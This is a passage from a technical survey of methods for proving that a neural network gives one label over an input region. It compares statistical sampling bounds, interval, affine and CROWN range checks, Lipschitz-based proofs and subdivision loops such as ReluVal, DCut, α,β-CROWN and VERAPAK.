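The bound limits how large the set of exceptions can be, but not where it lies. Suppose that 1,000 uniform samples from the interval 0 to 1 all agree, and that the sensor feeding the classifier reports only values between 0.500 and 0.502. This band is 0.2% of the interval, so the classifier could give another label on all of it without exceeding the limit of 0.30%. About one time in seven, none of the 1,000 samples would fall in the band. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in sampling, the share of exceptions in use is at most c times the limit. Here c is 500, which gives a useless limit of 150%.

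An adversary who can choose the input needs only one counterexample, however rare counterexamples are. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. But a search that followed its gradients along the spheres found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

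That closeness depends on the number of dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 90 dimensions, they found no errors in their search, but note that some may still exist. With one to three free inputs, a single tiny island is far from most of the region, but an adversary who finds it can still use it.

### Cells chosen after seeing the labels

The bound assumes that the cell was fixed before sampling. Subdivision breaks this assumption if it uses the same points to choose the cells and to test them.

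Suppose two labels each cover half of an interval, in stripes much finer than the gaps between samples, and a program labels 100 random points. The labels behave like tosses of a fair coin, so about half of the time there is a run of at least seven equal labels. A program that cuts wherever neighbouring labels differ would turn that run into a cell whose points all agree. The formula would then put the other label's share of the cell at no more than 35%, with 95% confidence, when the true share is 50%. The bound would therefore fail about half of the time instead of at most 5% of the time.

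The solution is to fix the cell first and then draw new points inside it. Statisticians call this "honest" estimation. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015) uses one sample to choose a partition and an independent sample to estimate the average in each part. Setting data aside can make estimates worse when data are scarce, and *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) finds that whether it helps depends on the sample size and the noise. Scarcity is much less of a concern with a classifier, because it can label as many new points as the test requires.

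Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of fresh samples in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. Their program, RF-ProVe, looks for boxes in which a network gives a desired output. It labels 20,000 random points and trains many shallow decision trees on them, each of which divides the region into boxes. It keeps the boxes whose training points all have the desired label, then draws new points in each box and discards the box if any of them has a different label. The table compares the full program with a version that skips the check on new points, on three simulated control tasks.

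| Task | Boxes, no new points | Wrong share, no new points | Boxes, new points | Wrong share, new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 19 | 0.39% | 22 | 0.3% |
| Lunarlander | 190 | 3.54% | 42 | 0.3% |
| Dubinsrejoin | 308 | 3.43% | 136 | 0.3% |

On two of the tasks, over 3% of the volume in apparently uniform boxes had the wrong output, and drawing fresh samples removed most of this error.

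The number of new points comes from the zero-disagreement bound. To limit the share of a box that is wrongly labeled to 0.5% with 99.9% confidence, RF-ProVe needs 1,379 agreeing points. But it draws no new points if the box already contains that many training points. The bound does not apply to such a box, because the program used those points to choose it.

Accepting a small error makes the program fast. On Dubinsrejoin, it took 66 seconds to cover 90% of the inputs with the wanted output, using 136 boxes. PREMAP, which proves that every box it returns is correct, took 656 seconds to cover 79%, using 1,002 boxes.

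### Ten thousand cells at once

Having 95% confidence in each cell does not give 95% confidence in all of them together. If just over 0.30% of the points in each of 10,000 cells had a different label, about 500 of the cells would still pass a test with 1,000 samples per cell.

The standard correction divides the allowed probability of failure among the cells. For joint confidence of 95%, each of the 10,000 cells gets δ = 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. The probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays within 5%. The limit for each cell becomes

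ln(10,000/0.05)/1,000 ≈ 1.2%.

Getting back to 0.30% takes about 4,100 samples per cell. This is only four times as many, because the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of cells. The cell count must include every cell the program tests, even those it later splits, since each test is another chance to accept a bad cell.

The correction is for programs that keep the cells that pass and cut the ones that fail. If someone fixes 10,000 cells in advance, draws 1,000 samples from each, and all 10 million agree, no correction is necessary. If more than 0.30% of any cell had a different label, the samples in that cell would all agree less than 5% of the time, so the full 10 million would all agree less than 5% of the time as well. If the cells are of equal size, the limit for the whole region is far lower, at about 3 in 10 million. Cutting the region doesn't improve that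 limit, since 10 million samples from the uncut region would give the same one.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ε-ProVe, a program that does need the correction. It maps the parts of a region where a network meets a requirement, such as a positive margin. The program draws 3,500 random points in a cell and records the lowest and highest output. It accepts the cell as safe if every sampled output meets the requirement and marks it as unsafe if every one violates it. Otherwise, it cuts the cell and draws new points in each part. It leaves out any cell that is still mixed at the size limit.

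The theorem gives two guarantees that jointly hold with a chosen probability (99.9% in the experiments). First, at most 0.5% of each accepted cell's volume violates the requirement. Second, the accepted cells cover at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the true safe part, where d is the number of inputs, if the safe part divides into boxes whose sides are at least k times the smallest cell side. With two inputs, this lower bound is 81% for k = 20 and 11% for k = 3.

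The theorem corrects for the number of cells returned, but it should correct for the number tested. The difference probably matters little at these settings. A cell with more than 0.5% violations passes with a probability of about 1 in 40 million, so 3,500 samples per cell are enough for about 40,000 tests. RF-ProVe doesn't correct for the number of boxes, so its guarantee holds only for each box separately. A joint guarantee over 1,024 boxes would need about 2,760 new points per box, twice as many as RF-ProVe uses.

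On one small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to return 335 cells covering 78.5% of the region. An exact method took 234 minutes and found that 79.1% of the region was safe. The choice of where to cut also affects the number of cells and the running time. In the paper's supplement, cutting a collision-avoidance region where the cut best separated safe from unsafe samples gave 2,462 cells in 27 seconds. Choosing the input to cut at random gave 22,853 cells and took over four minutes.

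The supplement also includes an exact recount of all 252 cells that the program accepted for another two-input network. Of these, 250 had no violations, and violations made up 0.031% and 0.0488% of the other two. Both shares are well within the guarantee, but the region label is false on those two cells, even though 3,500 random points in each had agreed. This is unsurprising, since a sample of that size misses exceptions this rare about 34% and 18% of the time, respectively.

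Given a collision-avoidance network that meets its requirement everywhere, ε-ProVe accepted the whole region as a single cell after one round of samples. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues then used a formal verification program to prove that the network meets the requirement throughout the region, which the samples alone had not proved.

### From shares to worst cases

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) point out in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that a limit on the share of exceptions does not limit how far the margin falls below zero in them. If we also bound how fast the margin can change, we can use the limit on the share to limit how far the margin falls. The margin has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm if changing every input by at most r changes the margin by at most Lr.

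If the margin at some point is −μ, it stays below zero at every point whose coordinates each differ from that point's by less than μ/L. The violation then fills a box of side 2μ/L, so a deep violation cannot be arbitrarily small in volume. With L = 20 and μ = 0.5, the side is 0.05. The table gives the number of samples from the unit cube (an interval or a square for fewer inputs) needed to hit such a box with 95% probability. If the violation is at a corner of the cube, only part of the box lies inside, so more samples are needed.

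| Free inputs | Share of the cube in the box | Samples needed | Samples needed at a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 24,000 | 190,000 |

The number of inputs now matters a great deal, although it did not affect the limit on the share. In *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) prove a general result of this kind for optimisation problems with uncertain constraints. They find that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the uncertainty, which they say appears to be inherent in the approach.

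If the labels agree at this many points, allowing for corners, violations of 0.5 or more are ruled out with 95% confidence, but shallower ones could remain. The scores give a stronger result if the lowest sampled margin is above 0.5. The region label then holds with 95% confidence, because any point with a margin of zero or less would be surrounded by a box where the margin is at most 0.5. But this argument requires a valid value of L, and given such a value, an even grid of 20, 400 or 8,000 points would give the same result with certainty.

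### Using samples only to choose the cuts

Random samples can also guide subdivision without being part of the proof. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to find the probability that a network meets a requirement when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. A probabilistic hull is a box aligned with that distribution, so a program can calculate the box's probability directly.

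The program repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability and samples points in it. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it favours samples near the boundary between them. It then fits a regression tree to the samples, uses the tree to cut the box into smaller ones, and applies a range check called CROWN to each. CROWN proves a box entirely safe or entirely unsafe, or leaves it undecided.

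The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of meeting the requirement, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The true value always lies between these bounds, so they need no confidence level. Unlucky samples can only lead to badly placed cuts, which is also why choosing the cells adaptively does not invalidate the bounds.

On nine collision-avoidance networks, the gap between the bounds ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. For one network, the program showed in 47 seconds that the probability was at least 98.47%. ProbStar, an earlier program, took 316 seconds to establish a lower bound of 93.37%. Simple bisection of the longest side did not finish within two hours on any of the nine. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points.

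An upper bound below 100% refutes the region label, because the program has proved that some box is entirely unsafe. For one of the nine networks the upper bound was 99.16%, so at least 0.84% of the probability was in such boxes. A lower bound of 98.47% does not prove the label, because the undecided boxes could still contain counterexamples. In these runs, Li, Chen and colleagues set aside boxes with a probability below 0.00001, which saves time but leaves those boxes undecided.

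## Proving one label over a whole cell

A range check passes a whole cell through the network at once. Each step takes in a set of numbers and returns a set containing every value the step can produce on the cell. The methods differ in how they describe these sets. The simplest description is a lowest and a highest value, which takes little more computation than running the classifier, but the cells often have to be very small for the proof to succeed. Richer descriptions take more computation and can prove a label over much larger cells.

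The same argument shows that a positive result proves the label, whichever bounding method is used. The input bounds hold throughout the cell because they define it. If the bounds entering a layer hold throughout the cell, so do the bounds that the layer's rule returns. Applying this to each layer in turn gives a number b such that g(x) ≥ b for every x in the cell, where g(x) is the stated class's margin over its closest rival. If b is positive, the stated class outscores every rival throughout the cell. Sampling can miss a narrow dip in g between the sampled points, but the bound accounts for such dips because it is calculated from the weights that produce them.

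With several rival classes, the program bounds the difference between the stated class's score and each rival's score, then takes the smallest bound. If the last layer computes the scores from the same neurons, each difference is a single weighted sum of those neurons. The program should bound that sum directly, which gives a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting.

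### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic keeps a lowest and a highest value for every number in the calculation. To get the lowest output of an affine layer, the program uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. To get the highest output, it does the reverse. For example, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 runs from −1 to 4 when x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1. For a ReLU, the program applies the ReLU to both ends, so the interval from −2 to 3 becomes 0 to 3. According to *SIRA* (2025), which uses interval arithmetic to design hardware for neural networks, similar rules cover many other kinds of layer, including sigmoid functions and pooling.

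Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 and the margin

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.5).

Both ReLU inputs are positive throughout the interval, so the margin is (x + 1) − (x + 0.5) = 0.5 everywhere. On a cell from a to a + w, the first ReLU's output is at least a + 1 and the second's is at most a + w + 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore gives a lower bound of 0.5 − w on the margin.

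| Subdivision depth | Cells | Cell width | Lower bound | Looseness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | cut |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | cut |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | proved |

The bound of 0 at depth 1 is not enough, because it allows a tie. The proof needs four cells, although the margin never changes.

Looseness is the gap between the returned bound and the true minimum margin in the cell. Here it equals the cell width. It arises because the subtraction rule treats the two ReLU outputs as if they varied independently, so it pairs the first one's value at the left end of the cell with the second one's value at the right end. This is called the dependency problem. Sharp and Jacobson illustrate it with 2x − x for x between −1 and 1. The expression equals x, but the interval rules give −3 to 3 (the paper mistakenly prints −1 to 2) instead of −1 to 1, so the bound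 depends on how the formula is written.

Networks make this worse because each layer adds and subtracts many quantities that depend on the same inputs. An affine layer multiplies the interval widths by the absolute values of its weights and adds the results, so opposing changes never cancel. If every neuron has 32 inputs with weights of 0.2 or −0.2 and every ReLU stays active, each layer widens the intervals by a factor of 6.4. Seven such layers widen them by a factor of about 440,000, even if the network's actual output barely changes.

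### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic also records where the variation in each quantity comes from. It writes a quantity as a central value plus multiples of symbols,

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + …,

where each symbol ε can be anything from −1 to 1. Two quantities that share a symbol vary together, so their variation can cancel. The lowest possible value is the central value minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Some verification programs use the same method under the name "zonotopes", as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains.

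In the example, the input is x = 0.5 + 0.5ε. The first ReLU receives 1.5 + 0.5ε, which runs from 1 to 2, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second receives 1 + 0.5ε, which runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and also leaves it unchanged. Subtracting gives

(1.5 + 0.5ε) − (1 + 0.5ε) = 0.5.

The symbol cancels, and the bound is exactly 0.5. One check proves the whole interval with no looseness and no cutting.

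Affine layers are always this exact. The program applies the weights to the central values and to the coefficients of each symbol, and adds the layer's constants to the central values. Looseness enters only at a ReLU whose input range runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, because its graph has a corner inside that range. The program replaces the corner with a sloping band that contains it:

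ReLU(y) = αy + β + βε_new, with α = u/(u − l) and β = −ul/(2(u − l)).

For a ReLU input y between −1 and 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so the output lies in a band within 0.25 of the line 0.5y + 0.25. The new symbol stands for the output's unknown position within that band. If the input's lower bound l is at least 0, the ReLU passes the input through unchanged, and if its upper bound u is at most 0, the ReLU outputs 0.

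These new symbols add a lot of computation. In a network with eight layers of 32 neurons, Sharp and Jacobson count 224 of them before the last layer, which means over 200 times as much computation as running the network once. A program can save time by merging several symbols into one whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients. The bound remains valid, but the merged symbols can no longer cancel each other.

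Affine arithmetic also suits low-dimensional regions of a high-dimensional input space. On a straight line between two images, all 3,072 colour values depend on one coordinate, so they can share one symbol. Interval arithmetic applied to the colour values would let each vary separately, so it would have to prove the label for the whole box of images that has the line as a diagonal. Combining the formula for the line with the network's first layer avoids expanding the line to this box, but interval arithmetic still discards the dependence on the shared coordinate in later layers.

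### Linear bounds and CROWN

CROWN, the range check mentioned earlier with probabilistic hulls, works backwards from the margin to find a linear function of the inputs that lies below the margin throughout the cell. For a network of affine layers and ReLUs, the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the following steps.

1. Find a valid range from l to u for the input of every ReLU on the cell. The tightest way described in the tutorial is to run this same procedure on the part of the network that leads up to the ReLU.
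2. Enclose each ReLU between two lines. If its range includes both signs, use sy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), where s is any slope from 0 to 1. Otherwise, use the exact value, y or 0.
3. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each that has a negative weight with its upper line.
4. Substitute the formula for the affine layer before those ReLUs, collect terms, and repeat until only the original inputs remain.
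5. Find the minimum of the resulting linear function over the cell by using the lowest value of each input that has a positive coefficient and the highest value of each that has a negative one.

The class 1 and class 2 network that served as the first example of subdivision shows what this gains. Its margin is x + 0.3 − ReLU(2x − 1) on the interval from 0 to 1, and a crude check needed three cells to prove it. The ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, and its weight in the margin is negative, so the program uses the upper line:

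ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ ((2x − 1) + 1)/2 = x.

The margin is therefore at least x + 0.3 − x = 0.3 on the whole interval. This is the true minimum, so the interval does not need to be cut. In the example with the constant margin of 0.5, both ReLUs stay on, and the same procedure returns exactly 0.5.

One backward pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient, according to Li and colleagues. The pass avoids most of the dependency problem because it collects the terms in each input before taking any minimum. Every value of the slope s from 0 to 1 gives a valid proof, so a program can search for the value that gives the highest bound.

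### How looseness shrinks with the cell

Both examples so far are easy for affine and linear methods. A harder one has two ReLUs that switch on inside the region:

g(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x − 0.25) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1.

The true margin is 0.1 up to x = 0.25, rises to 0.35 at x = 0.5, and stays there. The table lists the lower bound from each method, using the best slope for the linear bounds.

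| Cell | True minimum | Intervals | Affine arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.0875 | −0.025 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

None of the three methods proves the label over the whole interval. After one cut, linear bounds prove it on both halves, while interval and affine arithmetic each fail on one half and have to cut it again. Affine arithmetic does worse than interval arithmetic on the left half because its sloping band for a ReLU's output dips below zero, whereas interval arithmetic never puts the output's lower bound below zero. Both methods give valid lower bounds, so a program can calculate both and keep the higher one.

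Halving a cell in every direction roughly halves the looseness of interval arithmetic. Affine and linear bounds give the exact minimum on any cell where the program can show that no ReLU switches, because the network computes a single affine function there. Where a ReLU does switch, the gap between its true output and the line that bounds it from above is at most a quarter of the width of its input range. The looseness of affine and linear bounds on these cells also falls roughly in proportion to cell width, but the share of cells where a ReLU switches falls as the cells get smaller.

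When smooth functions replace ReLUs, halving the input range divides the largest error of a straight-line approximation by about four. The same holds for products, which matter for the surfaces stretched between four images because the blending formula contains the product uv. Li and colleagues give linear bounds for a product, and their lower bound is too low by at most the cell's width in u times its width in v, so halving both widths divides the largest error by four.

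A range check could therefore replace the point checks on an unrepaired patch of such a surface. The looseness from the blending formula would shrink quickly, so most of the remaining difficulty would come from the image classifier, which has far more ReLUs or other nonlinear steps than these small examples.

### Measurements on three-dimensional shapes

Sharp and Jacobson compared these methods on their networks for solid shapes, which label a point by the sign of the output. They fitted several networks to each of ten shapes, including characters, mechanical parts and 3D scans. Every network had seven hidden layers of 32 neurons and used either ReLUs or a smoother function called ELU.

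The test measured how large a region a single range check could verify. The program drew 10,000 random regions per shape and tried to prove that the output had one sign throughout each. The sizes in the table are the largest at which it succeeded for at least half. Running times are multiples of the time for one ordinary run of the network.

| Method | Length, one free input | Cost | Volume, three free inputs | Cost |
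|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.011 | 2.4 | under 0.000001 | 2.3 |
| Affine, all symbols | 0.821 | 95.3 | 0.003499 | 96.4 |
| Affine, largest symbols kept | 0.513 | 70.9 | 0.000906 | 69.0 |
| Affine, input symbols kept | 0.306 | 4.7 | 0.000267 | 6.7 |

In one dimension, full affine arithmetic proved a single label over segments about 75 times as long as interval arithmetic could. In three dimensions, it did so over volumes at least 3,500 times as large. A cube of the larger volume has sides of about 0.15, compared with less than 0.01 for intervals. Each interval check takes about one-fortieth of the computation, but that saving is far too small to offset the difference in volume. Sharp and Jacobson call interval arithmetic "largely ineffective" on these networks.

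The sizes also depend on the shapes. A region that the surface crosses counts as a failure however tight the bounds are, and the surface is more likely to cross large regions. The advantage of the tighter methods on regions with a single label may therefore be even greater than measured.

The best choice among the affine methods depends on the number of free inputs. In one dimension, keeping only the symbols for the original inputs settled nearly eight times as much length per unit of time as keeping all of them. It was also about eight times as fast in a separate test, in which Sharp and Jacobson traced rays of light to the surface. In three dimensions, the two versions settled nearly the same volume per unit of time. Sharp and Jacobson still recommend keeping all the symbols for most three-dimensional tasks, because the tighter bounds leave less space to explore.

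They then used range checks to subdivide the whole space around a shape. Their program proved that large cells were entirely inside or outside the shape, and kept cutting the rest until only tiny cells within 0.001 of the surface remained. This took 0.61 seconds. They calculated that a grid of samples fine enough to build a comparable tree would need 5.3 billion runs of the network. Those runs took 193 seconds, about 316 times as long. The tree also proves that every cell marked inside or outside has that label at all of its points. The samples could prove this only if combined with a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

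### Proving a cell from its centre

Given such a limit, one run of the network can prove a cell. Let L again be the margin's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. Every point of a cell with half-width r is within r of the centre c in each coordinate. Therefore

g(x) ≥ g(c) − Lr for every x in the cell,

and the label holds throughout the cell if the margin at the centre is greater than Lr.

Take L = 20 and a unit cube, and suppose that the margin is 0.5 at the centre of every cell. The half-width then has to be less than 0.5/20 = 0.025. Twenty cells per side make it exactly 0.025, which gives a bound of 0, so the proof takes 21 per side. That is 21 cells in one dimension, 441 in two and 9,261 in three. (Twenty per side is enough when every centre margin is strictly above 0.5, as in the earlier comparison with random samples.)

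The Lipschitz constant must apply to the margin and to the distance being used, but published constants often apply to the scores instead. In the maximum norm, the stated class's score could fall by Lr while a rival's rises by Lr, so the margin could shrink by 2Lr. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general factor as 2^(1 − 1/p) for the p-norm, which is 2 for the maximum norm and about 1.41 for Euclidean distance. If the 20 in the example applied to the scores rather than the margin, the cube would need 41 cells per side, or 68,921 in all.

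The choice of distance also affects the number of cells, because the corner of a three-dimensional cell with half-width r is √3 × r from the centre in Euclidean distance. If the margin's Lipschitz constant were 20 in Euclidean distance, the cube would need 35 cells per side, or 42,875 in all.

The usual way to get a valid constant is to multiply one constant per layer. An affine layer's Euclidean constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. In the example where the margin is 0.5 everywhere, the first and last layers each have a factor of √2, so L = 2. The bounds from the centre are −0.5 for the whole interval, 0 for halves and 0.25 for quarters, the same as from interval arithmetic. The true constant on this interval is 0, because the margin never changes.

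On larger networks, the product can be much too high. Sharp and Jacobson found values of around 100,000 for their shape networks, even when the networks closely matched the distance to the surface, which changes by at most one unit per unit moved. With L = 100,000 and centre margins of 0.5, proving the labels over the unit cube would take about 10¹⁵ cells.

A Lipschitz constant can be far smaller if it only has to hold within one cell. Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip, which sorts the ReLUs into those that are always on in a neighbourhood, those that are always off and those that might switch, and uses this to bound every gradient there. This is a range check on the slope instead of the margin. Sharp and Jacobson tested a related method that combines intervals with bounds on the derivatives. It settled segments 15 times as long as plain intervals could, but performed much worse than full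 affine arithmetic. Finding the exact constant is itself a hard problem, closely related to enumerating the network's linear pieces.

### Why a sampled slope proves nothing

The proof needs L to be an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope measured at sampled points is only a lower bound, even when there are many points. If the margin has a narrow dip between those points, the samples miss it, so it appears in neither the measured slopes nor the labels.

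CLEVER, a method from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a local Lipschitz constant by sampling the size of the gradient at random points near an input. It fits a distribution to the largest values found and uses the estimated upper end of that distribution as the constant. Luo and colleagues note that such estimates are often tight but provide no formal certificate.

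Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a network to demonstrate this. The network first rounds its input with a staircase function, which is flat except at the jumps. Random points almost never land on a jump, so nearly every measured slope is zero, and CLEVER's estimate implies that the output is constant. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps makes the function continuous but does not help much. If the ramps fill a thousandth of the input range, 100 random points all miss the ramps about 90% of the time.

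*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that a technique called BPDA deals with this case by replacing the staircase's useless gradient with that of a smoother function. This can make the estimate far more realistic if someone knows that the staircase is there, but the estimate is still not an upper bound. Goodfellow's broader complaint was that CLEVER can fail without any sign that it has failed.

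In practice, the shortfall can be tiny or large. *Parametric Electromagnetic Information* (2026) compares sampled slopes with guaranteed ones for networks that compress the field of a steerable antenna into a single number and then reconstruct it. The program divided the range of steering angles, the only free variable, into 100,000 pieces and used interval arithmetic to find an upper limit on how fast the reconstruction could change in each piece.

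For the ten networks that reconstructed every field accurately, the sampled value was within 0.2% of the guaranteed limit. For the less accurate networks, it was as much as 39% below. Some of that gap may come from a loose interval bound rather than a steep stretch that the samples missed, but we can't tell which from the samples. If a sampled value of 20 were 39% too low, the true constant would be about 33. The 21 cells that seemed sufficient to verify the unit interval would then be too few, and the proof would need 33 cells.

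## The subdivision loop and the cells it leaves undecided

To prove that a label holds over a whole region, a program runs a range check on each cell and splits any that fail, repeating until every cell passes. If the range check is sound and the cells cover the region, this loop never certifies a false label, but it can leave cells undecided or run forever.

### One pass through the loop

The program keeps a list of cells that it has not yet proved. At the start, the list holds only the region itself.

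1. Take a cell from the list. If the list is empty, report the region label as proved.
2. Look for a counterexample in the cell. If there is one, report it and stop.
3. Run a range check. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, discard the cell.
4. Otherwise, cut the cell in two, put both halves on the list and return to step 1.

The program stops cutting a cell when it has a proof, whereas the sampled procedure stops when the labels agree. For example, the earlier classifier on the unit square has a disc of class B around (0.25, 0.5) that contains none of the five checked points. The margin is negative inside the disc, so a sound range check cannot return a positive bound for the square, and the program has to cut it. If it halves the horizontal side, the centre of the left half is the centre of the disc, and running the classifier there refutes the label.

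ReluVal, a 2018 program, is an early example of this approach. It bounds each neuron with symbolic intervals, which are linear formulas in the network's inputs, and halves the cell along one input when the bounds are too loose. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use it as the established example of programs that cut one input at a time.

The input splitting in α,β-CROWN follows the same loop with tighter bounds and far more computing power. As Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial, the program usually first searches the whole region for counterexamples. The search starts from a large batch of inputs, follows the gradient towards lower margins, and moves any input that leaves the region back inside. If the search finds nothing, the program runs one range check on the whole region and cuts the region only if that check fails. It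 also keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller cells, where they may be easier to find. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of cells at once.

### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to halve the longest side of the cell. Li and colleagues also describe a rule that uses the linear lower bound from the failed range check. If the bound is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b and the cell has width wᵢ in input i, the program halves the side with the largest |aᵢ| × wᵢ, because varying that input across the cell lowers the bound the most.

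Suppose the bound is 0.2 + 0.1x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 4 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its lowest value is −2.8. The longest side is x₁, but halving it gives minimums of −2.8 and −2.6, while halving x₂ gives −1.3 and −2.8. In both cases one half keeps the old minimum, and that minimum can improve only because the program recalculates the bound on a smaller cell, where fewer ReLUs switch.

Li and colleagues often prefer the sensitivity rule but say that it does not always help. It can even prevent the loop from finishing. Add a second input to the two-ReLU example from the discussion of looseness:

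g(x, y) = 0.1 + ReLU(x − 0.25) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.01y, on the unit square.

The margin is at least 0.1 everywhere. With the best choice of slope, the linear bound on the whole square is −0.025 + 0.01y, which does not depend on x, so the rule cuts y. Both halves still span the full range of x, so they have the same bound, and the program keeps cutting y forever. The longest-side rule proves the label after cutting x once. One remedy is to treat every coefficient as at least 0.001 when choosing the side. The program would then cut x after four rounds of cutting y, and prove the label on every cell.

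Both rules cut parallel to the sides of the cell, which can be a poor fit for the network. Hjort and Rezine illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x),

and the claim that the output never exceeds 1. The second ReLU switches along the diagonal y = x. However small the cells are, one of them contains the corner (1, 1) and is crossed by the diagonal. If that cell is a square of side w, the linear upper bound on the output is 1 + w/2, which is always too high.

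A single cut along the diagonal solves the problem, because the output is y on one side and x on the other. Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, looks for such cuts. It picks a ReLU that might switch within the cell and uses the linear formulas that bound the ReLU's input to divide the cell into up to three parts: one where the ReLU is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and one where the formulas don't determine its state. The program then rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, and encloses each part in a box.

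The enclosing box can be larger than the part, which loosens the bounds again. In the example, the first check after the diagonal cut still gives an upper bound of 1.5. But the program has recorded that the ReLU is on in this part. When it repeats the check in the original coordinates using that fact, the output reduces to y and the upper bound is 1.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu, the family of collision-avoidance networks in the earlier examples. DCut analysed fewer cells in 93.53% of the tests. In one test it proved the property with 17,532 cells against ReluVal's 621,592, and in another with 64 against 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the tests, because it has to solve small optimisation problems to place each cut and enclose the parts. On these networks, that extra work usually took more time than analysing fewer cells saved. Hjort and Rezine suspect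 that DCut is worthwhile when the property depends on a strong correlation between some of the inputs, as in the diagonal example.

When a range check fails, a program can also discard the part of the cell that the check did prove. In the example without y, g(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x − 0.25) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. One valid linear lower bound is 0.1 − 0.5x. The check fails because this bound falls to −0.4, but the bound is positive for every x below 0.2, so only the interval from 0.2 to 1 still needs a proof. A second range check on that interval gives a lower bound of about 0.069, which completes the proof. This takes two checks and no splitting, whereas bisection needed three checks. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) builds this shrinking into the loop and also uses the linear constraints to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network.

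### When the loop ends

The loop is guaranteed to end with a proof if the margin has a positive minimum m over the region and the range check becomes tight as cells shrink. If the range check's lower bound on the margin is loose by at most C times the cell's longest side w, the bound on any cell is at least m − Cw, so every cell with w below m/C passes.

With the longest-side rule, all cells get that small after a limited number of cuts. If m = 0.1 and C = 4 on the unit square, cells pass once their sides are below 0.025. Six halvings of each side give 1/64, or about 0.016, so no cell needs a depth greater than 12. The argument requires every side to shrink, and the sensitivity rule did not shrink every side in the example with y.

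If the margin is negative somewhere in the region, the loop also ends, provided the program eventually processes every cell. The network is continuous, so the margin is negative at all nearby points of the region too. Subdivision eventually produces a cell containing only such points, and running the classifier at its centre gives a counterexample. A program that always takes the newest cell from the list may keep subdividing undecided cells around one point and never return to an older cell that contains a counterexample.

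That leaves a minimum of exactly zero. No rival class scores higher at any point, but a cell containing the tie can never get a positive bound. The claim about the larger of two inputs has this problem because its limit of 1 leaves no slack. If the limit were 1.1, halving both sides of each failing cell would prove the claim with ten cells, the smallest of which have sides of 1/8.

Exact ties are rare in tests of a single label but common in other tasks. A program that has to find every part of a region where the label holds cannot stop at the first counterexample. However often it subdivides the region, the decision boundary still crosses or touches some of the remaining cells, so the program needs a limit on cell size, depth or time.

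### A machine-checked proof for VERAPAK

VERAPAK, a Python program, continues after finding a counterexample. It isolates the counterexample in a smaller cell and puts the rest back on its list, until it has classified the whole region as safe or unsafe or runs out of time. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) modeled VERAPAK's subdivision step in Dafny, a language for programs with machine-checked proofs. They proved that the loop ends, that the parts of a cell fill it completely, and that the parts overlap only at their edges. If the parts left a gap, every later check could miss a counterexample there.

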